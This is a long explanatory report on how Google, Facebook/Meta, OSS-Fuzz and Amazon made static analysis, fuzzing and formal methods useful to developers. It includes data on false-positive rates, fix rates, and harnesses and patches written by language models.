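Google can also tolerate more missed bugs than some companies can. Most of its code runs on its own servers, where engineers can easily replace a faulty version. Makers of aircraft and medical devices can't do this, and the Google engineers accept that those companies may need to weigh missed bugs very differently. Even within Google, some teams wanted more than the standard checks. By January 2018, 2,500 projects had turned on at least one of about 70 optional analyses, some of which were too slow or too noisy to turn on for everyone.

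### AI-written comments and repairs

The system has kept growing. By 2026, 370 tools had each posted at least 100 findings in Google's code reviews, and the 10% limit was still the general guideline (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-Based Automated Diagnosis Of Integration Test Failures At Google*). Some of the newer tools use large language models, and their makers have run into familiar problems.

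AutoCommenter learned from reviewers' past comments to point out code that departs from Google's written best practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (Vijayvergiya, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) reports that in early use only about 54% of the feedback on its comments was positive. Some comments were correct but petty, such as a complaint about a missing full stop. The team suppressed comments that cited 22 troublesome guidelines and rewrote the explanations for the most commonly cited guidelines, and positive feedback reached the 80% target.

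They then ran a randomised experiment, which is rare in this field, giving the tool to about half of Google's developers. The tool had no detectable effect on review time, though coding became slightly faster. Google released it to everyone in October 2023.

AutoCommenter also gives some idea of how much click feedback misses. Vijayvergiya and colleagues compared code before and after review and estimate that developers resolved about 40% of AutoCommenter's comments. So most of the comments may be effective false positives under Google's strict definition, even though at least 80% of the feedback was positive.

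The 2026 figures also need careful reading. Ziftci and colleagues built a tool that reads the records of a failed test and posts the likely cause. Only 5.8% of the feedback on its posts was "Not helpful", but most of the rest came from reviewers asking code authors to fix something. The code authors themselves gave 51 "Helpful" and 30 "Not helpful" ratings, so 37% of their ratings were negative. Fewer than one post in 400 received any feedback, and unhappy users are probably more likely to give it, as Ziftci and colleagues point out.

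Language models can also write repairs for faults that have no standard correction. An early effort, *AI-powered patching*, fixed 15% of the bugs that sanitizers had found during testing. Sanitizers are tools that detect errors such as memory misuse while a program runs. In *Evaluating Agent-based Program Repair at Google* (2025), an AI agent made 20 attempts at each bug. Of the bugs that machines had reported, 73% received at least one plausible repair, but only 43% received one that inspection showed to be valid. For bugs reported by people, the figures were 25.6% and 17.9%.

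People have to read these repairs, so bad ones waste their time and reduce their trust, just as false alarms do. Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Abstain and Validate*, used a language model to skip bugs that the agent was unlikely to fix and to reject doubtful repairs. On 174 bugs reported by people, a strict setting raised the success rate from 11% to 53%, but the system offered repairs for fewer bugs. Google had accepted a similar tradeoff with static analysis.

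AI agents might eventually make deeper analysis more practical, since they can work through reports that engineers wouldn't have the patience to read. Google DeepMind (2025) built CodeMender, an agent that uses advanced static analysis, fuzzing and other methods to find the causes of security flaws. People still check the results. When Google began offering AI-written patches to open-source projects, its engineers reviewed each one first, because many maintainers were already receiving patches that took more effort to review than they were worth.

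Chrome, Google's web browser, has its own codebase and tools, separate from those that Tricorder serves. In July 2026 Google announced that language models were proposing repairs for most of Chrome's vulnerabilities. Other agents assess the repairs and write tests before a developer reviews them. Chrome 149 and 150 together fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 stable releases combined, according to Help Net Security's *AI takes on a bigger role in finding Chrome vulnerabilities* (2026). Google did not publish how many of the AI-written repairs it later withdrew or how many caused new faults, an omission that AppSec Santa (2026) criticised.

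## Facebook: the same analyser ignored overnight and used in code review

Facebook came closer than Google to showing how much it matters where and when developers see an analyser's reports. Facebook moved a static analyser called Infer from a nightly run into code review, and the share of reports that developers fixed rose from almost zero to over 70%. Peter O'Hearn, one of Infer's creators, dates the move to 2014 in the talk *Underapproximate Reasoning at Scale*.

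Infer came out of academic research on proving programs correct. According to Imperial College London's impact case study, *Infer*, two of the researchers founded a company in 2009 to sell the tool, and Facebook bought the technology and hired the engineers in 2013. They began with Facebook's mobile apps, where mistakes are harder to undo than on a website because a repaired app reaches a phone only when the owner installs the update. Calcagno, Distefano and colleagues write in *Moving Fast with Software Verification* that they started small to build trust. Facebook's records showed that many Android crashes came from missing values or from running out of memory, so they concentrated on the faults that cause those crashes.

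### From a nightly list to code review

At first Infer checked the whole Android codebase every night and produced a list of issues. The Infer team read the list and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. Developers fixed almost none of these issues, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false, which would have met Coverity's target.

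The team then ran Infer on each change that a developer sent for review and posted its reports as comments beside the code. The analysis and its false-positive rate were the same as before, but the fix rate rose to over 70%. When Facebook released Infer as free software in 2015, the company reported a recent fix rate of around 80%.

This surprised the Infer team but not Facebook's developers, who gave two explanations. One was the effort of switching context. A developer who gets a report about one problem while working on another has to stop, work out what the reported code does, and later get back into the original problem. During code review, the developer is already thinking about the code and discussing it with a colleague.

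The other explanation was relevance. It's hard to find the right person to fix an old fault, since whoever wrote the code may have left the company, and someone who knows the file may never have worked on the faulty part. If a change has just introduced the fault, the right person is usually whoever made it.

### What the comparison leaves open

The first sample was small, but luck is not a plausible explanation for the low fix rate. If developers had decided on each report independently and fixed 70% of such reports on average, the chance that they would fix two or fewer out of 20 would have been less than one in 20 million.

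Moving Infer from nightly runs to code review changed which faults it reported as well as when it reported them. In review, it normally reported only faults that the code change had introduced, whereas the nightly list covered the whole codebase, including code that people had been using for months. Google's survivor effect suggests that many of those older faults did little harm. The two sets of reports could therefore have contained the same share of false positives but very different shares of faults worth fixing. To separate the effect of timing from the effect of which faults were reported, Facebook could have reported a random half of the new faults during review and the other half the next morning.

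Fixing a fault also takes less work during code review, because the author is still editing the change and needs a colleague's approval anyway. A fault from the nightly list needs a new change and a new review. The colleague can also see Infer's comment, which makes it harder to ignore. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* counts a report as acted on if the author updates the change so that the report disappears, which doesn't guarantee a good repair.

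The result is still just as useful to someone deciding where to put a tool, because moving it into code review brings all these advantages together. But the result is weak evidence that interrupting people is the main problem. Code review also isn't enough by itself, as Google found with FindBugs.

### Checking a change without rereading the program

Infer could be used in code review only because it could return results faster than a full analysis, which in 2015 could take over four hours. The team thought a comment arriving even an hour after the change might be too late.

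Infer saves time by writing a short summary of what each function needs to run safely and what it may return. For example, it found a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, where one line called a function to work out a date and a line just below read the length of the result. The function could return nothing, which would have crashed the program. The missing value came from several calls further down, and the full explanation had 61 steps. Infer didn't have to repeat those steps when it reached the faulty line, because its summary of the date function already recorded that the function might return nothing. OpenSSL's developers fixed this and 14 other bugs that the Infer team reported.

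Summaries can also be reused. Infer still analysed the whole codebase every night, but now it stored the summaries. When a developer submitted a change, Infer analysed only the functions that had changed and those that depended on them, and used the stored summaries for the rest. For one of Infer's later analyses, checking the whole Android app took about 130 minutes on a powerful machine, while an average change took less than 12 minutes.

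This let Facebook use the kind of deeper analysis that Google had put off. In 2017 the Infer team looked at which bugs developers had fixed. For missing values, data races and security problems, more than half of the fixes were for faults that spanned more than one function, which is good reason to think the deeper analysis was worthwhile at Facebook.

Outside Facebook, Infer has run into one of Coverity's old problems, getting a program to build so that the tool can read it. *Fixed Detectors, Moving Code* (2026), an independent study of security analysers, records 232 build failures with one version of Infer and 108 with a later one. Most happened because code that the program needed was missing. Facebook's team had avoided much of this trouble by connecting Infer to the company's build system.

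### Zoncolan and the security engineers

Facebook built another analyser, Zoncolan, to find security and privacy faults in the more than 100 million lines of code behind its website. Zoncolan follows data from places where an outsider can enter it to places where it could do harm. In one example, a form for adding someone to a group put the person's username into a web address. An attacker could have entered a username that turned the form into one that deleted a user's account.

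The team designed Zoncolan by going through past security failures and asking how static analysis could have caught each one. Security engineers also test every new rule before it runs on all changes. Even then, not every report goes to the developer. Facebook's *Zoncolan* (2019) gives the routes by which the company handled more than 1,100 serious issues in 2018:

| Who gets the report | Which reports | Share of serious issues |
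|---|---|---|
| Author of the change | Kinds that are very rarely wrong | 46% |
| Security engineer on call | Kinds that need an expert's judgment | 33% |
| Other security engineers | The rest, usually after the change has gone in | 21% |

Google applies the same limit on false alarms to every analyser in code review. Facebook instead sends each kind of report to people who can cope with its error rate, and tries to improve those not yet accurate enough for developers. By 2019 about a third of Zoncolan's categories were running in code review.

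The security engineers handle the remaining alarms mainly through a dashboard, which is what failed at Google. The alarms come from periodic runs over the whole codebase, like the nightly runs that failed with Infer. Yet in one six-month period these runs found 122 severe problems, compared with 211 that Zoncolan caught in review. This works here because looking for security holes is these engineers' job, so an alarm doesn't take them away from their work. They can also judge alarms better than the average developers whom Baca, Petersen and colleagues tested.

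Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the severe security bugs that Facebook found, more than either manual reviews or reports from outside researchers. Its action rate, the share of reports that someone acted on, was above 80%. This isn't comparable to Infer's 70%, because a Zoncolan report counts as acted on once a security engineer opens a task for another team. Facebook also knew of about 11 vulnerabilities that Zoncolan should have caught but didn't.

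### How many errors are too many

The Infer and Zoncolan teams accepted more false positives when a missed fault would do more damage. They had little tolerance for missing a possible crash in a mobile app, and still less for missing a security hole. Simple arithmetic supports them. Reading every report saves time overall if

p × B > t

where p is the tool's precision, B is the number of hours saved by catching a real fault, and t is the number of hours needed to read a report. Suppose each report takes half an hour. If a typical fault would cost two hours later on, more than 25% of the reports have to be real. If the fault is a security hole that would cost 500 hours, one real report in a thousand is enough.

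The formula leaves out the loss of trust that Coverity saw, so who reads a report matters as much as what fault it describes. A product developer spends the half hour, while most of the benefit goes to the company and its users. A security engineer has more reason to continue, and can report each false alarm to Zoncolan's developers to help them improve the tool. The acceptable error rate therefore depends on both the reader and the fault. Coverity's 30% was a reasonable limit for ordinary developers and ordinary bugs, but a specialist looking for rare and serious faults could work with a much less precise tool.

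### RacerD: a proof given up for a deadline

In early 2016, members of the Infer team began work on a tool to prove that a program contained no data races. Checking every possible order of events is impractical. Two sequences of n instructions can interleave in C(2n, n) ways, the number of ways to choose n things from 2n. For just 40 instructions each, a computer checking a billion orders a second would need over three million years. The team hoped to avoid checking every order by reasoning about which locks protect which data.

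Late that year, engineers working on News Feed, the main screen of Facebook's app, heard about the project. They were about to make part of the Android app do several things at once, which meant reusing hundreds of pieces of code that nobody had written with this in mind. They wanted the tool immediately, but even a first version of the proof tool was one or two years away. The team therefore gave up the proof and agreed with the engineers on what a simpler tool, RacerD, had to do. Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues (2018), in *RacerD*, list the requirements:

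- Its reports had to be ones that developers would find useful and act on.
- It had to follow races through any number of function calls.
- It could not depend on developers first marking which lock protected which data.
- It had to report on a change within 15 minutes.
- It had to handle the common, simple uses of locks accurately, but not the intricate ones.

The last requirement allowed RacerD to miss some races by design. Java programmers can mark data as "volatile", which affects how different threads see it, and the rules are complicated. RacerD reports no races on volatile data, on the assumption that anyone who uses the mark knows what they are doing. Facebook's *Open-sourcing RacerD* gives an example of a real race that the tool misses for this reason.

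Coverity had left out race checkers because users couldn't understand the reports. RacerD's early reports were also hard to use, sometimes with tens on one line. The team removed near-duplicates and showed the full chain of calls leading to each side of the race. Developers fixed more than 2,500 of its reports in the year to March 2018, and News Feed's scrolling performance improved by more than 5%. Benjamin Jaeger, an engineer on the project, said that without Infer, which includes RacerD, the conversion "would not have been tenable".

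Hundreds of the 2,500 fixes didn't repair a race and only added notes to the code about how it was meant to run. The fix rate was about 50%, lower than Infer's earlier rate. Blackshear and colleagues argue that some of the unfixed reports were correct, but the real cause was in another team's code or developers fixed the problem in a later change. Another of their checks, which in theory had no false positives, had a fix rate of only 70%. They conclude that about 30% of reports go unfixed for reasons other than being wrong, which leaves RacerD with a false-positive rate of around 20%. This is a rough guess, and the 30% can't be a constant, because Infer's fix rate was around 80% in 2015, which left only about 20% unfixed.

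Nobody could measure what share of the races RacerD reported were real, because quite often neither the code's author nor the reviewer could decide, even after hours of work. Static analysis, like interpretability, therefore doesn't always have an easy ground truth, but developers still found RacerD useful enough to rely on.

The team knew of only three races that RacerD had missed during the conversion, and it later fixed the errors in the tool that had caused them. There may have been others, since races are hard to notice and reproduce. The project had originally aimed to guarantee that the tool missed no races. It eventually led to a different guarantee, when Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey (2018) proved in *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of RacerD reports only real races.

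### What Meta has reported since 2019

Facebook (now Meta) has extended the approach to other programming languages. Pysa checks the Python code behind Instagram, and Mariana Trench checks Android apps. Pysa sends its results to either the developer or a security engineer, depending on the type of issue and how reliably Pysa detects it (Facebook, 2021). It takes about an hour to check a change, far longer than Infer's team wanted for Infer, but the alternative was a manual review lasting weeks or months.

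The company says that automated tools helped detect more than half of the security bugs it found in the first half of 2021. Meta's *Bug bulletin* (2022) reports that by July 2022 its static analysis tools were helping to find about 70% of the vulnerabilities it discovered, and that Zoncolan had helped find over 1,300 bugs that year. These figures don't show a steady rise from 43.3%, because that figure covered only severe bugs and only Zoncolan. The share could also grow because other methods found fewer bugs. Neither announcement includes a fix rate or a count of missed bugs, so both are weaker evidence of how well the tools work than the 2019 figures.

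According to its website, Infer still runs on every code change for a large range of Meta's projects, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. However, Infer's manual marks the analysis that Facebook bought in 2013 as obsolete and due for removal, with a newer analysis called Pulse replacing it.

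## OSS-Fuzz: fuzzing spread when someone else paid for it

Google and Facebook built their analysers for their own code and had staff to maintain them. Open-source projects often have no such staff, and their maintainers may be volunteers, even though most commercial software includes some open-source code. In 2016 Google began fuzzing the most important open-source programs at its own expense, through a service called OSS-Fuzz. By January 2025 the service had fuzzed 1,288 projects (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*).

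Fuzzing seems much less common elsewhere. Wolff, Shariffdeen and colleagues surveyed 44 software practitioners in March 2023 for *Shifting Fuzzing Left in Software Workflows*, and only 20% used fuzzing at work.

### How a fuzzer gets deep into a program

Random changes alone rarely get a fuzzer far into a program, because the program rejects most damaged files at the first check. Most modern fuzzers therefore record which parts of the code each input runs, and use this to decide what to try next. This is coverage-guided fuzzing, and it repeats five steps, often hundreds of times a second:

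1. Pick an input from the corpus, a collection of saved inputs.
2. Mutate it, for example by changing or deleting a few bytes.
3. Run the program on the result and record which code runs.
4. If the input reached code that no earlier input had reached, add it to the corpus.
5. If the program crashed, save the input and report it.

Suppose a program accepts a file only if the first four bytes are correct, and checks them one at a time. A fuzzer that guesses all four at once has a one in 256⁴ chance, or about one in 4.3 billion, of being right on each guess. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input with the correct first byte, because that input passes the first check and reaches new code, and then works on the second byte. Each byte takes about 256 guesses, so the coverage-guided fuzzer needs about 1,000 in all, plus those that change other parts of the file.

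The fuzzer also works better when it starts with good sample inputs. The manual for libFuzzer, LLVM's widely used fuzzer, recommends a varied set of valid and invalid inputs, such as small image files for a graphics library.

Many memory faults don't crash a program. The program may read two bytes past the end of a block of memory, get whatever is there, and carry on. Engineers therefore usually combine fuzzing with sanitizers such as AddressSanitizer, which stops the program at its first memory error and shows the line responsible.

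The engineer who receives the report also gets the input that caused the error. Running the program on that input should make it stop at the same line, so the engineer can confirm the fault without trusting the fuzzer or following a long argument. After a repair, the engineer can run the same input again to check whether the repair worked. Coverity's users had no such input to run, and they often decided that true reports were false.

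Some fuzzer crashes depend on timing or on the machine, and engineers can't reproduce them. Other reports are correct but unwelcome. In its first five months OSS-Fuzz reported more than 300 cases of programs running too long or using too much memory, and Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017) acknowledge in *OSS-Fuzz* that not every project considers these bugs. Of the 19 experienced users who gave Wolff and colleagues an opinion, ten said fuzzers' reports were mostly irrelevant or a mixture of relevant and irrelevant. Google's analysis teams would probably count many of these reports as effective false positives, even though the crashes were real.

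Fuzzing also needs an automatic sign that something has gone wrong. A program that calculates the wrong interest on a loan doesn't crash, and no sanitizer stops it. In the same survey, 39 of the 44 practitioners said it was important to test that software does its job correctly, more than chose any other property. But most were not willing to write the rules a fuzzer would need to check this.

### From a university experiment to a free service

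Barton Miller and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin introduced fuzzing in 1990, when they fed random characters to standard Unix programs and crashed many of them. By 2016, efficient coverage-guided fuzzers, including AFL and libFuzzer, were available, and Google was using them on parts of Chrome.

Open-source projects had fewer resources, but their faults could affect far more people than their own members. Heartbleed, a fault in OpenSSL that became public in 2014, exposed about two million web servers. Google developed OSS-Fuzz with the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which technology companies set up after Heartbleed to support important open-source software. To qualify for OSS-Fuzz, a project needed many users or a critical role in the world's computer systems.

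Google's *Announcing OSS-Fuzz* (2016) gives an early example from FreeType, a library that displays text on over a billion devices. A few hours after a developer introduced a bug that made the library read memory it shouldn't, OSS-Fuzz found it and notified the maintainer. The maintainer fixed the bug and OSS-Fuzz confirmed the fix, all within a day. The report came while the code was still fresh in the developer's mind, as reports did for Facebook's developers in code review.

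Google took over much of the work, but not all of it:

| OSS-Fuzz supplies | The project supplies |
|---|---|
| Computers, fuzzers and sanitizers | Fuzzing harnesses |
| A fresh build of the program, normally every day | Instructions for building it |
| A private bug report, with the range of code changes that introduced the fault | A repair |
| A test of whether the repair worked | |
| A daily report on which code the fuzzers reached | New harnesses for the code they missed |

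Google soon began to pay for some of the work in the right-hand column too. In May 2017 Chang and colleagues wrote that joining the service and fixing everything it found was often a significant amount of work for people who might be doing it in their spare time. Google offered important projects $1,000 for joining and up to $20,000 for integrating well. Up to $5,000 of that was for efficient harnesses that reached more than 80% of the code, and another $5,000 was for making them part of the project's regular testing. *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (Görz, Schilling and colleagues, 2025) describes later rules that reward projects for reaching more than half their code or for raising coverage by at least 10%.

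OSS-Fuzz provided money, but it also put pressure on maintainers to fix bugs. It keeps each bug report private until developers fix the bug, but for no longer than 90 days. After that the details become public, so a maintainer who ignores a report leaves users exposed to a published fault.

Google's project page, *OSS-Fuzz*, states that by May 2025 the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* gives a count of more than 1,300 projects.

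Developers also acted on most of the reports. Of the 72,660 that Shirai and colleagues collected, 56,173 (77%) had the status "Fixed". In the five projects that Imtiaz and colleagues followed, developers fixed between 27% and 50% of the Coverity alerts. The reproducing input probably explains part of the difference, and the 90-day deadline, which Coverity's reports didn't have, may also contribute. The two counts also work differently, because OSS-Fuzz tests whether the saved input still triggers the fault, and a code change made for another reason can stop it from doing so.

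OSS-Fuzz found a bug in the first session in 36% of the 878 projects that Shirai and colleagues studied, and in the second session in 20%. People had often been using this code for years, but a fuzzer tries inputs that ordinary users never would, so Google's survivor effect gives less protection here. By the 26th session, OSS-Fuzz was finding bugs in fewer than 5% of projects, and the rate then settled at a median of 2.19%. Nearly all the projects had one session a day, so about eight sessions a year find a bug in an average project. Continuing to fuzz is worthwhile mainly because the code keeps changing. Earlier research attributed 77% of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz found to recent changes.

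OSS-Fuzz grew from 47 projects in May 2017 to more than 1,000, but this doesn't prove that the free service caused the growth. Fuzzers also improved during those years, and Google selected projects whose maintainers had unusually good reasons to care about security. A fair test would compare the selected projects with similar ones that had to run their own fuzzers. Still, few volunteers could have afforded to fuzz their code every day for years, so the subsidy probably made a substantial difference.

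### The work left to developers

A harness may be only one function, but writing it takes knowledge of the code under test. It has to turn the fuzzer's bytes into whatever that code expects, make the necessary calls in the right order, and clean up afterward. For a photo library, it might present the bytes as a file, call one function to read the picture's size and another to decode the picture, and then release the memory. The whole program also has to compile with the fuzzer and sanitizers attached.

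*A Qualitative Usability Evaluation of the Clang Static Analyzer and libFuzzer* (Plöger, Meier and Smith, 2021) compared the two tools by watching newcomers use them. The participants were 32 master's students in computer science and six players of Capture the Flag, a competitive hacking game. Most got the static analyser running without significant problems, but they had severe trouble getting libFuzzer to run at all. In a follow-up study, students who received help with the setup still struggled with both libFuzzer and AFL.

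In *The Human Side of Fuzzing*, Nourry, Kashiwa and colleagues (2023) found that working developers have problems with fuzzing similar to those of students, although students may find it harder. They read 829 randomly chosen discussions from OSS-Fuzz's public issue list and from the projects it fuzzes, and 171 of these described a difficulty with fuzzing itself. The most common difficulty, at 18%, was setting up, building or using the fuzzer. About 12% involved a fuzzer incompatible with the project's environment, and 11% involved failures developers couldn't reproduce.

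Another 97 discussions were about problems with a fuzzing service, mainly OSS-Fuzz. In about a fifth of these, the project worked on the developer's machine but not on Google's. In 13%, developers couldn't see the logs or bug reports they needed. OSS-Fuzz had therefore created some new work, though less than it removed.

Nourry and colleagues also surveyed 106 people who used fuzzing. More than half said they always or often had difficulty producing the right inputs or reaching particular parts of a program, and 60% had seen fuzzing break their build. One respondent complained that "Build systems are the devil," which Coverity's engineers would have recognised. Only 7% of the people invited replied, though, and those with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

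Experienced users still face these difficulties. *A Qualitative Analysis of Fuzzer Usability and Challenges*, by Zhao, Guo and colleagues, reports interviews with 18 of them, held between October 2024 and April 2025. They considered fuzzing indispensable, but many found the tools hard to configure and badly suited to the rest of their work. Fuzzers gave them little feedback about whether a setup was good, so they often relied on rules of thumb, and their ideas of how fuzzers worked were inconsistent. All of them had kept using fuzzers, and people who gave up might have described worse problems.

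Most of the practitioners in the 2023 survey were not fuzzing experts, and 23 of the 44 had never used a fuzzer. Although 33 said they would include fuzzing in the automatic checks on their code, only about 40% were willing to write a harness. Of the 21 who had used fuzzers, 14 said that difficulty of setup or use was an obstacle. The survey's 20% figure represents only about nine people. Even with a random sample of 44, the true share could have been anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and this sample wasn't random because Wolff and colleagues recruited through their contacts.

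Speed is another obstacle. While writing code, most of the practitioners would wait no more than five minutes for a fuzzer, and few would wait more than an hour for an automatic check on a change. Wolff and colleagues tested existing fuzzers under these limits on ten bugs introduced by known code changes. The fuzzers found roughly half the bugs in five minutes and 60% in an hour. These results are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well fuzzers would do on unknown bugs, because OSS-Fuzz had already found all ten.

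### Enrolled for seven years and mostly untested

The number of projects enrolled in OSS-Fuzz doesn't show how thoroughly each one is fuzzed. OSS-Fuzz had been fuzzing GStreamer, which many Linux computers use to open sound and video files, for seven years when a researcher at GitHub found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, and they reached about 19% of its code. By comparison, OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and those for bzip2, a compression program, reached 93% of its code.

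The researcher blames a false sense of security. Many developers aren't security experts, and once their project has joined OSS-Fuzz, they may assume Google is protecting it and forget about it. In some projects the build had failed, so OSS-Fuzz wasn't testing anything. This is similar to buying a CASE tool and not using it, but it's harder to notice because the fuzzers usually do run every day.

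A coverage percentage can also mislead, because it depends on what the total includes. The fuzzers for Poppler, a library that displays PDF files, reached about 60% of its code, which is above average. But a common document viewer built on Poppler also came with a second library, for a different file format, that the OSS-Fuzz build didn't include. The 60% didn't cover that library, and the researcher found a critical vulnerability in it. Even within a project, the total normally leaves out code that the compiler removes because no harness can reach it. Adding a harness can therefore lower the percentage while increasing the amount of code tested.

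Coverage can also fall without anyone noticing. The developers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, learned from a 2024 security review that they had accidentally cut their fuzzing coverage drastically some time before. In mbedtls, an encryption library, the number of lines the fuzzers reached stayed almost constant while the code grew, so the percentage covered steadily declined.

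These cases seem to be exceptions. Görz and colleagues followed 342 projects and 9,609 versions of their harnesses, and found that average coverage fell only slightly over several years. About 5% of harnesses lost more than five percentage points of coverage within six months of their last update, and that share rose with time. Most harnesses keep working with little attention, which makes writing one easier to justify. But a project that joins with two harnesses and never adds more can keep its low coverage for years. Görz and colleagues worked with the OSS-Fuzz team to add measurements that warn maintainers when coverage falls.

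A program can have full coverage and still be unsafe. In an example from GitHub, a fuzzer ran one function 1,910 times and reached the faulty line, but never tried the value that would have made it divide by zero. Fuzzers also usually stop each run after a fraction of a second, so they miss faults that take longer to appear.

### Harnesses and patches written by AI

Even with Google's funding, maintainers still had one main task, which was writing harnesses. In 2023 Google showed that language models could write and improve harnesses with less effort from maintainers. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that this increased coverage and helped OSS-Fuzz find new vulnerabilities in OpenSSL and other important software.

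However, a bad harness can produce convincing false alarms. Suppose a library requires programs to open a file before reading from it. If a harness doesn't do this, the library may crash, and the engineer will get a real sanitizer message and an input that reproduces the crash every time. But the mistake is in the harness, and the library may have no fault. Someone who knows the library still has to work out whether the bug is in the harness or the library.

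Language models make this mistake often. One system, described in *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025), found 15 real bugs but also caused 43 false crashes, a precision of 26%. Many of its harnesses called functions before the library was ready for them or passed arguments that made no sense. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) reports a better result from 23 projects. The researchers attributed 44 of 81 crashes to faulty harnesses and reported the other 37 to the projects as real bugs, though two of these proved to be false positives. They fixed the faulty harnesses themselves, which spared maintainers most of the false alarms.

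AI can do some of this sorting. *FuzzAgent* (2026) presents a group of AI agents that write harnesses and investigate each crash before reporting it. About 20% of its reports were false, compared with 94% to more than 99% for three earlier tools. The agents reported 128 suspected bugs. The researchers rejected 20 when they tried to reproduce them and excluded six more after hearing from maintainers. Maintainers had acknowledged or fixed 90 of the remaining 102.

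When the researchers gave the 20 rejected cases to a different language model, it correctly identified the harness as the cause in 14 of them, so better models should reduce these errors further. Other mistakes may be harder to eliminate because they depend on rules that a library's maintainers follow but have never written down. A computer can't check a harness against these unwritten rules the way it can check each step of a machine-written proof.

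Finding more bugs also gives maintainers more to fix. In July 2026 Google connected OSS-Fuzz to its AI agent CodeMender. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory fault in a C or C++ project, CodeMender receives the crash details and the code, looks for the cause and writes a patch. The system checks that the patched program compiles, no longer has that crash, and still passes its other tests. Projects already in OSS-Fuzz get these patches unless they opt out, and Google sends none to projects whose rules restrict AI-written code.

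In the 2023 survey, 31 of the 44 practitioners said a proposed patch would be very useful, and they valued patches more than a reproducing input. That input still matters because it lets Google test a patch automatically before anyone reads it. But the test can't show that the patch is right, since a patch might prevent one crash without removing its cause.

Maintainers have reason to be careful about AI-written reports as well as patches. According to Kilian and Ingram, AI agents that search code for vulnerabilities without fuzzing often produce many false positives, and developers have to spend time working out which reports are real. They say OSS-Fuzz has a "near-zero" false-positive rate but give no figure, and the rate will stay low only if the harnesses are correct. Google says its engineers' review of each patch is a temporary measure for the trial period. If that review ends, maintainers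 will have to catch bad patches themselves.

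## Formal methods: design checking at Amazon and full proof of the seL4 kernel

Formal methods can cover every value, whereas a fuzzer can miss the one that makes a line of code fail. But formal methods have a reputation for taking enormous effort to check very small programs. Amazon and the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had two of the best-known successes. Amazon's engineers mainly checked designs, often before anyone had written the code. The seL4 developers proved that their finished code did what its specification required.

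### A correct design and faulty code

Suppose a storage service keeps each file on two servers, a main one and a backup, so that customers lose nothing if one of them fails. To check this design, engineers write a model of it that records only which servers are working, which have the file, and whether the customer has received a confirmation. They also write down a rule: once the customer has a confirmation, at least one working server has the file. A program called a model checker then tries every event that could happen first, every event that could follow each of those, and so on until it has covered every state the model can reach. It soon finds this sequence:

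1. The main server saves the file.
2. The main server sends the confirmation.
3. The main server fails before copying the file to the backup.

The engineers change the design so that the confirmation goes out only when both servers have the file. If no more than one server fails, the rule now holds in every state. But a programmer could still misplace the line of code that sends the confirmation, and checking the model again wouldn't reveal the mistake.

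Conversely, a design can be correct while the code that implements it has a fault. To find a name in a sorted list, a program can look at the middle entry, discard the half that can't contain the name, and repeat. It might calculate the middle position as (low + high) / 2. This works if whole numbers have no size limit, so a model of the design that assumes this passes its check. In Java, however, the usual type of whole number can't exceed 2,147,483,647. In a very long list, low + high can pass that limit, and the result becomes negative. Java's own library contained this fault for years.

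A proof about the code has to show that every intermediate result stays within the limit, and it can't show this for low + high. Rewriting the calculation as low + (high − low) / 2 solves the problem. Since low is never negative or greater than high, half the difference lies between 0 and high − low, so the result lies between low and high, which are both within the limit for any list.

Some projects both check a design and prove properties of the code. category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes engineers on the Monad blockchain who modelled a rule about users' balances before anyone started programming it. They found the first bug within a few weeks. Their proof covered only the model, so they later proved that the real program's C++ function was equivalent to the model.

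### How TLA+ spread at Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out storage and computing power on huge numbers of machines, any of which may fail at any moment. Its engineers already used design reviews, code reviews, static analysis and heavy testing, but some bugs survived because they needed an unlikely combination of events. Such combinations happen often at this scale. When Amazon's storage service S3 was handling 1.1 million requests a second, an event with a one-in-a-billion chance per request would have happened about every 15 minutes.

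*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) describes how AWS engineers began checking designs in 2011 using TLA+, a language for specifying systems with basic set theory and logic. An engineer writes, usually in a few hundred lines, every step the system can take, including crashes, lost messages and operators' mistakes. The engineer also states what must never happen, such as losing saved data, and what must eventually happen, such as answering each request. A model checker called TLC then searches for a sequence of steps that breaks one of these rules. TLC can't search a system of unlimited size, so engineers check one they think is large enough to expose any mistake.

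Newcombe at first ignored formal methods because of their reputation. Pamela Zave, a researcher outside Amazon, then used Alloy, a language similar to TLA+, to find serious bugs in Chord, an award-winning design by a group at MIT. Newcombe tried Alloy, found that it couldn't express some of what Amazon needed, and moved to TLA+. His attempts to persuade colleagues failed because engineers had almost no time for such methods unless they had a pressing need.

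The need arose with DynamoDB, a database that AWS launched in January 2012. Rath had designed how it copies data between data centres, tested it extensively under simulated failures, and written informal proofs that uncovered several bugs. Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote a detailed specification in a couple of weeks. Running on ten machines, TLC found a bug that could lose data if failures and recoveries happened in a particular order. The shortest sequence that triggered it had 35 steps. Reviews and tests had missed it, and Rath was convinced that more of the same would not have found it. TLC later found two more bugs, both serious, in other parts of the design.

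TLC's bug reports probably helped, because each one gives the exact sequence of steps that breaks the rule. An engineer can follow the steps one at a time, much as a fuzzer's user can replay a crash.

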